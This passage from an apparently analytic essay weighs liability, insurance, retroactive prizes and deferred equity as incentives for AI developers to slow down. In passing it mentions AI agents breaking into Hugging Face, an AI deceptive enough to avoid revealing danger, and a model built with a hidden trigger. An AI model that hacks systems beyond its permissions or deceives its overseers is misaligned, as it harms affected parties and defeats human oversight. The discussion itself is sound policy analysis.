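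If M is $10 million, F is 3 and the victims lose $5 million, the company owes $135 million if two conditions apply, $3.6 billion for five and $98 billion for all eight. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a court would probably have counted at least two, since the programs were agents with a wide range of tasks. Lawyers would have fought over the rest because each additional condition would triple the amount owed.

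Hanson's rule is easier to apply than Weil's, but its multiplier is a guess. Hanson thinks the rule is worth having whatever the true risk, because if foom is very unlikely, there will be few near misses and the rule will cost little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about extinction, said it could help if countries enforced it worldwide. Hanson later added that most of the extra money should go to a much wider group than the victims, because otherwise people might gain by getting hurt.

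Both proposals depend on small accidents to reveal which systems are dangerous. An AI good enough at deception might cause none until it was too late. The best reply is that weaker systems would probably try similar things earlier and fail, and their developers would then have to pay.

Under strict liability, victims don't have to show that the developer was careless, but they also have to show that its model caused the harm. This could be difficult if another company had modified the model or if hackers had used several models at once.

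### Insurance and the nuclear industry

The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a version of Weil's plan in which developers must buy more liability insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities. Like the bonds for Texas drillers, this insurance would make developers pay early, even if no accident ever happened.

*Foom Liability*, a response to Hanson's piece of the same name, recommends requiring the most ambitious AI companies to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author first thought Hanson's plan would amount to a near-total ban on AGI, but later considered it modestly better than any likely ban or pause. The main difficulty is finding anyone to sell the insurance.

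Nuclear power shows how little private insurers will cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of private liability insurance per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of the country's roughly 95 large reactors share the extra cost. Each owes a retrospective premium, charged after the accident, of up to about $158 million per reactor, paid at no more than about $25 million a year. The two layers together provide about $16 billion, and the owners owe nothing beyond that.

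The retrospective premium provides far more money than insurers would, and nobody has to set it aside beforehand. But the cap is low compared with the possible harm. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion. American reactor owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium, so its effect on their behavior is hard to judge. They inspect one another's plants through an organization they founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, but the premium may not be why, since they also had reason to fear that another accident would turn the public against all of them.

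Five AI developers could provide $100 billion in the same way if each promised $20 billion. They would then have a reason to watch one another's safety work. But each would owe the $20 billion no matter which of them caused the accident, so the premium, like the shared disaster in Tan's race model, would give a developer no reason to let a rival go first. This matters less in nuclear power, where a utility that takes three extra months over repairs doesn't risk losing its whole market. An AI scheme should therefore charge the company that caused the accident much more than the others. The developers might also be unable to pay when victims needed the money, since a serious AI accident could make all their share prices collapse.

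Another proposal would have the government cover the extreme risks and charge each developer a fee based on how dangerous its models are. Someone would still have to estimate the tiny probabilities, but a regulator could do it once for each model instead of leaving it to a different jury in every lawsuit.

Insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A few specialist insurers sell AI cover, but in much smaller amounts than these proposals require. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower.

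### The law in late 2026

No U.S. federal law settles who must pay when an AI agent causes harm, so victims rely mainly on state tort law, which lets people sue for injuries. They usually have to prove that the developer was negligent or that its product was defective. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that tort law can adapt to AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But he also said that hacking laws may be hard to use because prosecutors have to prove intent, and he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

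The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI companies liable for what they build (Bracken 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). But experts warn that American law may not cover agents that go rogue (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

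Several bills would fill the gap, though none is law yet. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced one that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with damages and criminal penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

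The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it passed, even over earlier conduct. A developer might therefore be held liable for a model released today under a law passed in 2028. If developers take that possibility seriously, the bill could encourage some care before it becomes law.

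Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield them from liability in some cases where doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools. A draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One Senate draft would combine new negligence and strict liability claims against developers with limits on state AI regulation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

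California has gone further than Congress. Since January 2026, a company sued there cannot argue in its defense that its AI acted autonomously, and users can sue over some safety failures by companion chatbots. The state's main law on frontier developers, SB 53, requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, which is very little for a company that expects to gain $1 billion by releasing early.

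The EU's new product liability directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, and where the technology makes proof too difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Claims generally expire ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The directive doesn't cap damages, but only individuals can use it, not companies. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

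### What developers have lobbied for

In April 2026 OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from lawsuits over "critical harms." According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, the protection would have covered only developers that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and that met some basic transparency requirements. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore have owed no damages. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety plans and make them liable for certain harms to children.

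Miller (2026) reported in *It's just a bill* that, after an outcry, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in May that it did not support the liability shield. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework that would replace state laws on the same frontier risks. It recommended keeping developers accountable for severe harm, without "blanket safe harbors."

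That phrase leaves room for narrower protection. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) calls it a stance rather than a standard. The proposal doesn't specify who could sue, how careful a developer would have to be or whether following the framework would protect it in court. Khan also warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, there could be a period with neither in effect.

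OpenAI has a reasonable argument for emphasizing rules other than liability. In July its head of global affairs wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) that the government should try to prevent harm instead of relying mainly on accountability afterward. Khan notes that damages cannot undo a catastrophe. In September OpenAI backed a measure that would require independent safety audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), though audits are also cheaper for a developer than unlimited damages.

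Not all AI developers have asked for immunity from liability. Bessent accused them of wanting an exemption in exchange for slowing down, but Amodei asked in his plan for a much narrower waiver, covering certain conversations between companies about safety. In 2024, Anthropic had asked California to rely more on liability after a catastrophe and less on penalties before one, which would keep developers liable but delay the cost to them.

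### Lawsuits over harm to users

Lawsuits over chatbots offer some evidence of how developers respond to claims. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company announced new safety features the same day and later built a separate model for teenagers. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 it agreed to settle this and several similar cases.

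The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his suicide. They alleged that OpenAI had cut short safety testing of its GPT-4o model to launch ahead of Google, so their case is partly about racing. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. In court it denied responsibility and argued that Raine had broken its terms of use.

The companies were probably responding to more than lawsuits, since journalists, senators and the Federal Trade Commission were also investigating children's use of chatbots in 2025. Still, the changes came within months of the claims, and Character.AI gave up part of its business. These measures made existing products safer for a particular group of users, but did not require either company to spend longer testing its next model.

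### Anthropic's bill for pirated books

The clearest example of an AI developer paying a large sum for something it did years earlier concerns copyright. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books to build a library for training its models. William Alsup, the judge in the resulting lawsuit, wrote that the company could have bought books but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog."

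| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Anthropic downloads the books |
| August 2024 | Authors sue |
| June 2025 | Alsup rules that training on books was legal but keeping a pirated library was not |
| September 2025 | Alsup gives preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion settlement |
| October 2025 | First payment of $300 million due |
| September 2027 | Last payment due |

At a 15 percent discount rate, a five-year wait would have halved the bill, a far smaller reduction than DuPont got from its delay.

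Anthropic's growth mattered more. At $20 each, the books would have cost about $140 million, more than the $124 million the company raised in its first large funding round in 2021. By the time it settled, investors valued it at $183 billion, so the settlement cost less than 1 percent of its value. If the company had failed, the authors would have had little to collect. A young developer in that position may expect to pay a delayed penalty only if it can easily afford to.

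The potential damages were still a serious threat. Anthropic's settlement covered about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, but the law allows up to $150,000 for each work a company willfully copies. The maximum would have been about $72 billion, or 40 percent of Anthropic's value at the time.

Fear of liability seems to have changed Anthropic's behavior before anyone sued. According to Alsup's ruling, the company became less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons." In early 2024 it hired a former Google executive to obtain books legally, and it then bought and scanned millions of printed ones. But it had already trained models on pirated copies, and it kept the pirated library. When it was sued, it won on the question that mattered most to its business, whether it could train on books at all.

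So far, developers have responded to liability by changing the specific practices that brought lawsuits, or seemed likely to, and by trying to limit what they owe. There is little sign that liability has slowed them down. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it cited the model's safety results, not the risk of being sued.

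## Could retroactive prizes pay for restraint?

Liability makes a developer pay after its model has hurt someone, whereas a retroactive prize would reward it years later for having been careful. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be, according to P2P Foundation's *Retroactive Public Goods Funding*. If that is true of AI safety, donors wouldn't have to guess today which precautions will matter.

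### Who carries the risk until payment

In early 2022 ProjectTogether, a Berlin nonprofit, moved money and staff from other projects to help refugees from Ukraine. Funders paid for the work afterwards, when they could see what it had achieved, according to Protocol Labs, a company that develops blockchain software. ProjectTogether took most of the risk, and could do so only because it had other money to spend in the meantime.

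Impact certificates let investors take over this risk. A certificate is a share in whatever a project later earns from retroactive funders. Suppose a research team needs $1 million to develop a test for deceptive AI and has a 25 percent chance of winning a $10 million prize in five years. The claim to the prize is worth about $1.4 million today to an investor who wants to earn 12 percent a year, so the team could raise its $1 million by selling about 70 percent of the claim. If the team wins, the investor gets about $7 million and the team gets about $3 million, but if it doesn't, the investor loses the $1 million.

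The arrangement depends on investors trusting the funder. If they thought there was only a 50% chance that the funder would pay a prize the team had won, the whole claim would be worth about $700,000, and the team couldn't raise enough.

### A prize for AI developers

To create a prize for restraint, several foundations might put money in a trust in 2027 and publish the rules. A five-year wait would begin when an outside evaluator finds that some company's model can do most AI research without human help. A panel that the developers accepted in advance would then decide whose conduct reduced the risk of a catastrophe and divide the money among them.

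A developer would enter by registering specific commitments, such as three months of tests before each major release. It would also let an auditor keep sealed copies of its test results and release decisions, because the panel could not rely on the company's own account years later. Once the developer had finished the tests, it could sell its claim on the prize to an investor willing to wait. The trust could reserve some of the money for individual researchers.

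Nobody has run a prize like this. The trials so far have involved much smaller sums and easier questions.

### Can judges recognize good work afterwards?

Optimism, which runs a blockchain network built on Ethereum, has held the largest trial of retroactive prizes, rewarding people whose past work has helped the network. In the first round, 22 voters divided $1 million among 58 projects, according to Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021). Optimism paid the prizes in later rounds in OP, its own crypto token. The second round gave 10 million OP to 195 projects and people, according to FAUN.dev's *RetroPGF Round 2 Results*. The third gave 30 million OP to 501 projects.

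According to Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, the third round gave 146 voters 644 projects to judge, too many to evaluate thoroughly, and some applicants tailored their profiles to win votes. According to Cervone, who analyzed the ballots, the smaller fifth round awarded 8 million OP to 79 of about 130 applicants, and voters judged projects within categories.

Owocki (2026) says in *Retroactive Funding Ecosystem* that voters in early rounds tended to reward names they knew. Later rounds relied more on measures such as user numbers, which can favor work that is easy to count. Restraint would score badly on such measures, since a model a company holds back has no users.

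In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander and the prediction-market company Manifold tested impact certificates. They promised at least $20,000 for forecasting projects, to be paid after about six months. Alexander reported in *Impact market mini grants results* that investors spent $33,220 on 18 projects. Five judges valued the results at $21,125, and the organizers then chose to pay $10,000 more for two projects they especially liked. Three of the 18 made a profit for their investors. The most successful investor paid $300 for the entire impact certificate of a course at the University of Maryland and received $7,500. Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10.

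Judges could disagree widely even about work they had seen. One valued a project to fund investigative journalism in India at $50,000, more than twice what the others gave all 18 projects combined. The median valuation was $1,000. The project was unfinished, so the judges had to predict its future, which retroactive funding is supposed to avoid. A panel that met in 2034 while AI was still becoming more dangerous would also have to predict.

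There is little sign that investors have improved funding by finding good projects before the funders do, as they are supposed to. Manifund (2024), a nonprofit that grew out of the first trial, ran three more programs. In one, investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects that Alexander had not funded directly. To attract more investors, Manifund had given 24 people a total of about $17,000 of a donor's money to invest. In another program, Manifund paid $16,000 to 12 projects, but the best of them had raised nothing from investors, so an ordinary prize would have worked as well. Manifund had still not found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

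One of Manifund's founders later conceded in *What happened to impact markets* that certificates weren't worth the complication at such a small scale. The founder still thinks large impact markets could work, but suggests that many projects should become ordinary companies, which can already sell shares to investors and compete for prizes.

### Will the payer still be there?

A prize can fail because its funder collapses, even when the deadline is only three months away. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed or changed its views on the future of AI. FTX went bankrupt within two months, and Nick Beckstead, who had announced the contest, told entrants that the fund was now very unlikely to pay. The following year another funder, Open Philanthropy, held a contest on similar questions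 with $225,000 in prizes, according to Schukraft and Favaloro (2023).

FTX's collapse also hurt an attempt to build an impact market for AI safety. Its organizers worked on the idea for about two years and considered payments that would be due if humanity survived the arrival of AGI. After the collapse, they could not find any retroactive funders.

A payer that survives can still change its plans. Optimism set aside 859 million OP, a fifth of all its tokens, for retroactive funding. By August 2026 it had committed only 9.5 percent of that amount, according to Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026). It had paused the program and expected to release no more OP through it before May 2027. Optimism has not broken its promise, because it still holds the other tokens for future rewards. But it now wants any such rewards to support its current priorities, which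 are winning business customers and expanding its main network. Someone who built free software in 2025 in the hope of a reward has no date by which to expect one.

The OP token had also fallen to around $0.09 by August 2026, more than 93 percent below its peak, according to Coin360. At that price, all the tokens left for retroactive funding were worth about $70 million.

A trust that holds dollars or government bonds would avoid most of these problems. A smart contract, a program that releases money automatically when certain conditions hold, could do the same. But with either one, the panel could still decide on a small reward after a developer had given up three months it could not get back, which economists call a hold-up problem. Fixed sums for specific conduct would protect the developer better than a promise to pay whatever its restraint turned out to be worth.

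Keeping the money in a trust may also be expensive. Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that donors who expect very high investment returns should prefer to pay later, because their money could more than double in the meantime. A reader objected that this saves money only if the donor expects better returns than the people competing for the prize. A developer that expects its own shares to double every year would want the prize to double for each extra year of waiting. The trust could buy AI shares to keep up, but a serious AI accident might make those shares collapse just before careful developers were due their reward.

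### What worked for vaccines

Governments have already used the promise of a large later payment to change what companies do. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward buying vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes how the pledge worked.

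Each company promised to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 per dose. In return, it received a share of the fund as an extra payment on its first doses. GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year, 15 percent of the expected need, which entitled each to 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. The contract solved the hold-up problem by fixing the terms before the companies expanded their factories.

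By 2020 health workers had given the pneumococcal vaccine to more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the program, acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international body bought without such a commitment. Coverage in poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. This result is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two vaccines.

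The program had two advantages that a prize for restraint would lack. Laboratories can test a vaccine and officials can count the doses. The vaccines were also in late-stage trials when donors made the pledge, so the money mainly encouraged companies to build factories. The program is therefore weaker evidence on whether a distant reward can bring about something new. Kremer and colleagues add that politicians may put little effort into a distant target, because its benefits might come only after they have left office.

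One lesson about price does carry over. When success is worth far more than it costs, a donor should worry more about offering too little than about overpaying. In one calculation, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if the lower price created even a 4 percent risk that companies would refuse to take part. Similarly, a $10 billion prize that developers ignore may be worse than a $20 billion prize that they accept, even if $15 billion would have been enough.

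### What delay does to cancer research

Drug companies already work for a kind of delayed prize, since they earn nothing from a new drug until its trials are over. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied how the length of the wait affects what companies develop. Trials of drugs for late-stage cancer are relatively short because researchers soon learn whether patients live longer, while trials of drugs for early-stage cancer, or of ways to prevent it, take much longer. The study found that private companies invest too little in these slower projects.

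Companies have two reasons to avoid long drug trials: they are impatient, and a patent usually runs for 20 years from filing, so a longer trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition. If a drug would earn $1 billion a year under patent and the company discounts future earnings at 10 percent a year, the patent is worth $4.7 billion at filing with a five-year trial, but $0.9 billion with a 15-year trial. Guaranteeing 15 years of protected sales after the longer trial would raise that to $1.8 billion. A prize for AI safety has no patent to expire, but the wait alone would still greatly reduce its value.

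Williams told Medical Xpress (2015) that the public sector is more willing than private companies to invest in long-term projects, which suggests that harder science does not fully explain why slow projects attract less money. Public funders may also be filling a gap that companies have left.

One remedy Budish and colleagues consider is the surrogate endpoint, an early sign that can stand in for survival in a trial. For AI, a fund could pay part of a prize as soon as an auditor confirmed that a company had run the tests it promised. This would shorten the wait, but it would work only if the tests predicted which models are dangerous.

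### Why restraint is harder to reward

To reward restraint, a panel has to know what a company would otherwise have done. When Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, outsiders could see the new date but not whether the company would have been ready in November. A developer hoping for a prize could announce an unrealistically fast schedule, miss it, and claim the delay as restraint. It could also withhold a model from the public while using it internally to build the next one.

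Proving that the restraint helped would be harder still. If there has been no catastrophe by 2034, the delay may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. People who know all the public facts about OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about whether founding them made the world safer.

A badly designed prize could even reward recklessness. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) point out that certificates for disastrous projects and useless projects are both worth nothing, so investors can profit from a gamble that is bad for the world on average. A company might race to AGI, arguing that it would be more careful than its rivals, then claim a prize for saving the world if all went well.

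The panel could instead judge each decision by what the company knew at the time. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that this would be enough, because people who know that a gamble succeeded tend to underestimate how risky it was. A reader suggested requiring a deposit that judges could destroy if a project did harm. That would discourage some bad gambles, but it wouldn't remove the fear of losing a race, and it would be useless after a catastrophe that left no judges.

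Even with perfect judges, the prize would have to be enormous. If waiting three months cost Anthropic 1 percent of its $1.5 trillion value, the loss would be $15 billion. On the assumptions behind the earlier $20.2 billion prize, Anthropic would need a prize of about $303 billion. If payment after five years were certain, the prize could fall to about $75 billion, 50 times the vaccine pledge. That would pay for one pause by one company, and its rivals would need similar offers to pause as well.

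A prize paid to every developer if humanity survives would not require judging anyone's conduct. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a prize makes the leader more careful. But a developer that expects its rivals to determine the outcome could race and still collect the same money as a company that waited.

### Prizes for individuals and for research

Influencing employees costs far less than influencing companies. In the earlier example, skipping the tests was worth about $273,000 today to an engineer with unvested shares. At the engineer's discount rate of 10 percent, a prize of about $1.1 million, sure to be paid to winners after five years, would outweigh that if being careful raised the chance of winning by 40 percentage points. Offering such prizes to 200 engineers would cost at most $220 million.

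But engineers seldom decide when to release a model, and their employer might forbid them to accept money for delaying it. A founder with a $30 billion stake has much more control, but if a delay cost the founder 1 percent of that stake, the prize would have to be about $1.5 billion at a 15 percent discount rate to make up for the loss. Prizes for individuals are therefore less promising for founders than for staff who refuse to approve, or who report, a release that breaks the company's own rules.

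Staged payments would also help people who cannot wait long. A comment on Delaney's essay proposes a $1 billion "Rolling Hindsight prize" covering ten years of work. For each of those years, ten successive juries, one a year over the next decade, would each judge who had done most to make things go well that year and award $10 million. At a 15 percent discount rate, ten equal yearly payments are worth half their face value today, compared with a quarter for a single payment after ten years. Later juries could also stop rewarding work that had begun to look harmful. The prize could matter to researchers, but $100 million for each year's work is too little to matter much to a frontier developer.

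Prizes generally suit research better than restraint. A safety researcher who enters a contest gives up time or salary, whereas a developer that pauses may give up its lead. Other people can also test many research results. Delaney mentions a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger in a model deliberately built to misbehave. A donor can see that someone has found the trigger without knowing in advance who will succeed, or what the winner would have done without the prize.

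Writing a contest rule for making AI safe in general is much harder. In a 2022 study that took only about 16 hours, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, considered a prize of up to $1 billion for solving important problems in alignment. It guessed that a reasonably successful contest would attract about 175,000 hours of research, which works out at about $5,700 an hour for a $1 billion prize. The study's numbers are very rough, but Rethink Priorities suggested that a $100 million prize might attract nearly as much work. The main obstacle was finding an important question that outsiders could work on and that had a clear answer. A poor question could waste talented people's time or draw them into making AI more powerful.

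Contests can also discourage researchers from sharing early results, since a rival might use them to win. Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way for people who publish partial results or promising failures. Teams that cannot afford to work unpaid would still need ordinary grants.

Delaney thinks the most promising target is tools for verifying how companies use their computers. One proposed device would restrict a data center to running finished models, so that nobody could use it to train new ones. A donor could promise to buy a set number of these devices once they met a technical standard, much as the vaccine donors promised to buy doses. Engineers could test the devices before the donor paid. If they worked, they would make one kind of restraint visible, so a developer could slow its training without taking its rivals' word that they had done the same.

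## How do AI companies and their staff respond to deferred equity?

AI developers already give their staff delayed rewards, mostly as equity, but nobody has yet offered a frontier developer a large prize for restraint. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025 (Fore 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). That was about six times what Google paid around the time of its listing, after adjusting for inflation, and the total was nearly half of OpenAI's revenue. The terms of this equity, and what employees have done while holding it, offer the most direct evidence on how delayed rewards work inside AI companies, though this evidence comes from a handful of cases, none of them an experiment.

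### Competition over the vesting cliff

OpenAI had the industry's usual 12-month vesting cliff until April 2025, when it cut the wait to six months. That December it told staff it was removing the cliff. xAI had made a similar change in the summer. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, attributes the changes to competition for researchers.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that ending the wait before equity starts to vest was also meant to encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Suppose a new engineer's grant is worth $6 million and vests over four years. With a 12-month cliff, an engineer who lost the job after 11 months would leave with nothing. If the shares vested monthly from the start, the engineer would leave with about $1.4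 million.

Simo presumably meant risks such as trying an ambitious idea that might fail, not releasing a dangerous model. But ending the vesting cliff also protects new employees who annoy managers by reporting a safety problem. When staff wait a long time for equity, the employer can threaten those who speak up with losing it, so a shorter wait is not always bad for safety.

The changes fit the prediction that competition for staff will push companies to drop deferral. In the earlier example, a developer that deferred a researcher's $5 million package for five years had to spend $7.9 million to match a rival that paid immediately. If new hires at OpenAI no longer have to wait even six months for their equity, a company that added a five-year safety condition to its grants would look much less attractive to recruits.

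However, competition has not ended deferral. Removing a cliff lets the first shares vest sooner but does not by itself bring forward the last ones. OpenAI also competes by offering more equity, and Nusca reports that it expected to spend $6 billion on stock pay in 2025. Companies may have dropped only the part of the wait that recruits disliked most, the initial period when they could lose all their equity.

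Senior staff sometimes choose to wait longer for their pay. In 2025, before merging with xAI, SpaceX let its president, Gwynne Shotwell, take most of a $5 million award as cash or stock units that vested over five years, or as options that vested over six. She chose the options, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its share listing. Options can pay far more than cash if the company grows quickly. Her choice suggests that executives will accept a long delay if the possible gain is large enough, but a safety condition would add to the delay without adding to the gain.

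### When Anthropic's staff can sell

Even after shares have vested, a lock-up can delay their sale, usually for 180 days. Lise Buyer, who advises companies on share listings, says lock-ups stop insiders from selling just before a bad quarter and reassure new investors (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk can’t sell a single SpaceX share for a year*). Both purposes serve people buying the shares rather than people a dangerous product might hurt.

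Before its listing, Anthropic considered longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. It settled on a long lock-up for founders and an early-release exception for other insiders. The table combines release dates from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) with the final deadlines from Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026).

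| Date | What shareholders can sell |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 315 million shares held by directors and officers other than the founders, current and former employees, and consultants |
| December 15, 2026 and January 5, 2027 | Up to 303 million more shares on each date |
| January 19 and February 2, 2027 | Up to 353 million more shares on each date |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Another 1.7 billion shares |
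| May 2027 | Lock-up ends for most holders after 180 days, or sooner after first-quarter results |
| November 2027 | Lock-up ends for founders after 365 days, or sooner after third-quarter results |

At the offering price of $83, the shares that insiders could sell on the first day were worth about $26 billion. The releases between December and February include investors' shares, and many employees have to wait until spring to sell most of theirs. Founders may be able to sell some of theirs after about 180 days.

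Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held about $232 billion of equity at the listing, according to reports cited in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, though early employees probably have far more than recent hires.

The lock-up gives these employees some reason to be careful about dangers that appear within months. If hackers used a new model to attack hospitals in January, Anthropic's share price might fall before most employees could sell. But if a model released in November 2026 caused a disaster in 2029, employees would have been free for more than a year to sell all the shares they held at the listing.

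The lock-up could also discourage caution. When Anthropic decides in January whether to postpone its next model's training again, most employees will still hold most of their shares. If another delay lowered the price by 5 percent, the average employee would lose about $2.2 million on paper. Investors might welcome the delay, especially if they feared an accident, but employees have an unusually large stake in how the market reacts.

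Employees who can sell their shares have good reason not to wait, because the price can drop quickly. Anthropic's shares fell 21 percent from their opening price of $111.50 on November 19 to $87.64 at the close two trading days later. An employee who wants to buy a house or spread their risk will tend to sell early, as the executives in the vesting studies did.

SpaceX's lock-up, which began with its June 2026 listing, has 15 dates for sales. After its first quarterly results as a listed company, most insiders could sell up to 20 percent of their eligible shares, and another 10 percent if the price was at least 30 percent above the offering price, according to Quartz (2026). The price condition rewards insiders for a quick rise in the share price. Musk has to wait 366 days, with no early release, and can then sell everything at once. Gerut notes that he has usually borrowed against his Tesla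 shares instead of selling them. A shareholder who can borrow this way has money to spend before a lock-up ends, but still loses if the price falls.

A longer lock-up would also delay when Anthropic's founders could reduce their financial stake while keeping much of their influence. The founders control a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to profits, according to Anthropic's filing. These votes are separate from the founders' ordinary stock, so they could sell that stock and keep the votes.

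### What Musk has to achieve to be paid

Musk's pay is among the longest-deferred in the industry. He runs SpaceX, which owns xAI, and the carmaker Tesla, which is developing self-driving cars and robots.

| Award | Company value required | Other main conditions | Earliest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2025 | $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion | Targets for vehicles, driving subscriptions, robots, robotaxis and profit | 7.5 years after the grant |
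| SpaceX, January 2026 | $0.5 trillion to $7.5 trillion | At least one million people living in a permanent colony on Mars | When the colony exists |
| SpaceX, March 2026 | $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion | Data centers in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year | When the data centers exist |

Musk also has to stay at the company that made each award. Every award comes in parts, which he earns as the company's value passes higher thresholds. At Tesla, shares he earns in the first five years vest after seven and a half years, and shares he earns later vest after ten. None of the conditions in SpaceX's filing or in Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025) concerns safety. The last two parts of the Tesla award also require a succession plan, so the company was able to include a condition unrelated to growth.

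The March award is the most closely connected to the AI race. It replaced an xAI award that depended only on the company's value and Musk's continued employment. He had already received about 25 million SpaceX shares for reaching the first threshold, but the company canceled them in the exchange. The new terms delay his reward and make it harder to earn. They also give him a reason to build enormous computing capacity, which a developer could use to train more powerful AI.

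The January award has no time limit (Ervine (2026), *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*). It could be worth $600 billion or more, and estimates of when the colony might exist range from several decades to never (Roytburg (2026), *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing*). If Musk were certain to receive $600 billion in 30 years, the award would be worth about $9 billion today at a discount rate of 15 percent, or $139 billion at 5 percent. The $9 billion is little more than 1 percent of the roughly $700 billion of SpaceX shares he was expected to own at the listing. If Musk is impatient or doubts that the colony will exist, his ordinary shares probably influence his decisions much more than the award does.

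Part of this deferred pay gives Musk control immediately, however. He can already vote the unvested shares from both SpaceX awards, although he may never own them outright.

SpaceX said it would adopt the clawback policy that American listing rules require. The policy would probably cover the awards, since they depend on the company's market value, but SpaceX could use it to take them back only over errors in its accounts.

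Musk's bargaining position helps explain why a board might not ask for a safety condition. Before the Tesla award, he had said he might pursue other interests if he did not get enough voting power and assurances about his past pay. Two firms that advise shareholders recommended rejecting the award, but more than 75 percent of the votes cast favored it. Meridian, which advises companies on executive pay, thinks other technology companies may need such awards to keep their leaders during the AI race.

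Equity isn't the only reason to race. Fore reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman owned no equity in the company as of February 2026 and had a salary of $76,001 in 2024, yet OpenAI has competed fiercely. Altman has a fortune from other investments, and changing a chief executive's shares wouldn't affect a wish to be first.

### The OpenAI staff letter

Employees' equity figured in the November 2023 dispute over who should run OpenAI. The board fired Altman on November 17, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. TIME notes that the staff "held valuable equity" and that Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for his return. He returned as chief executive within five days of being fired.

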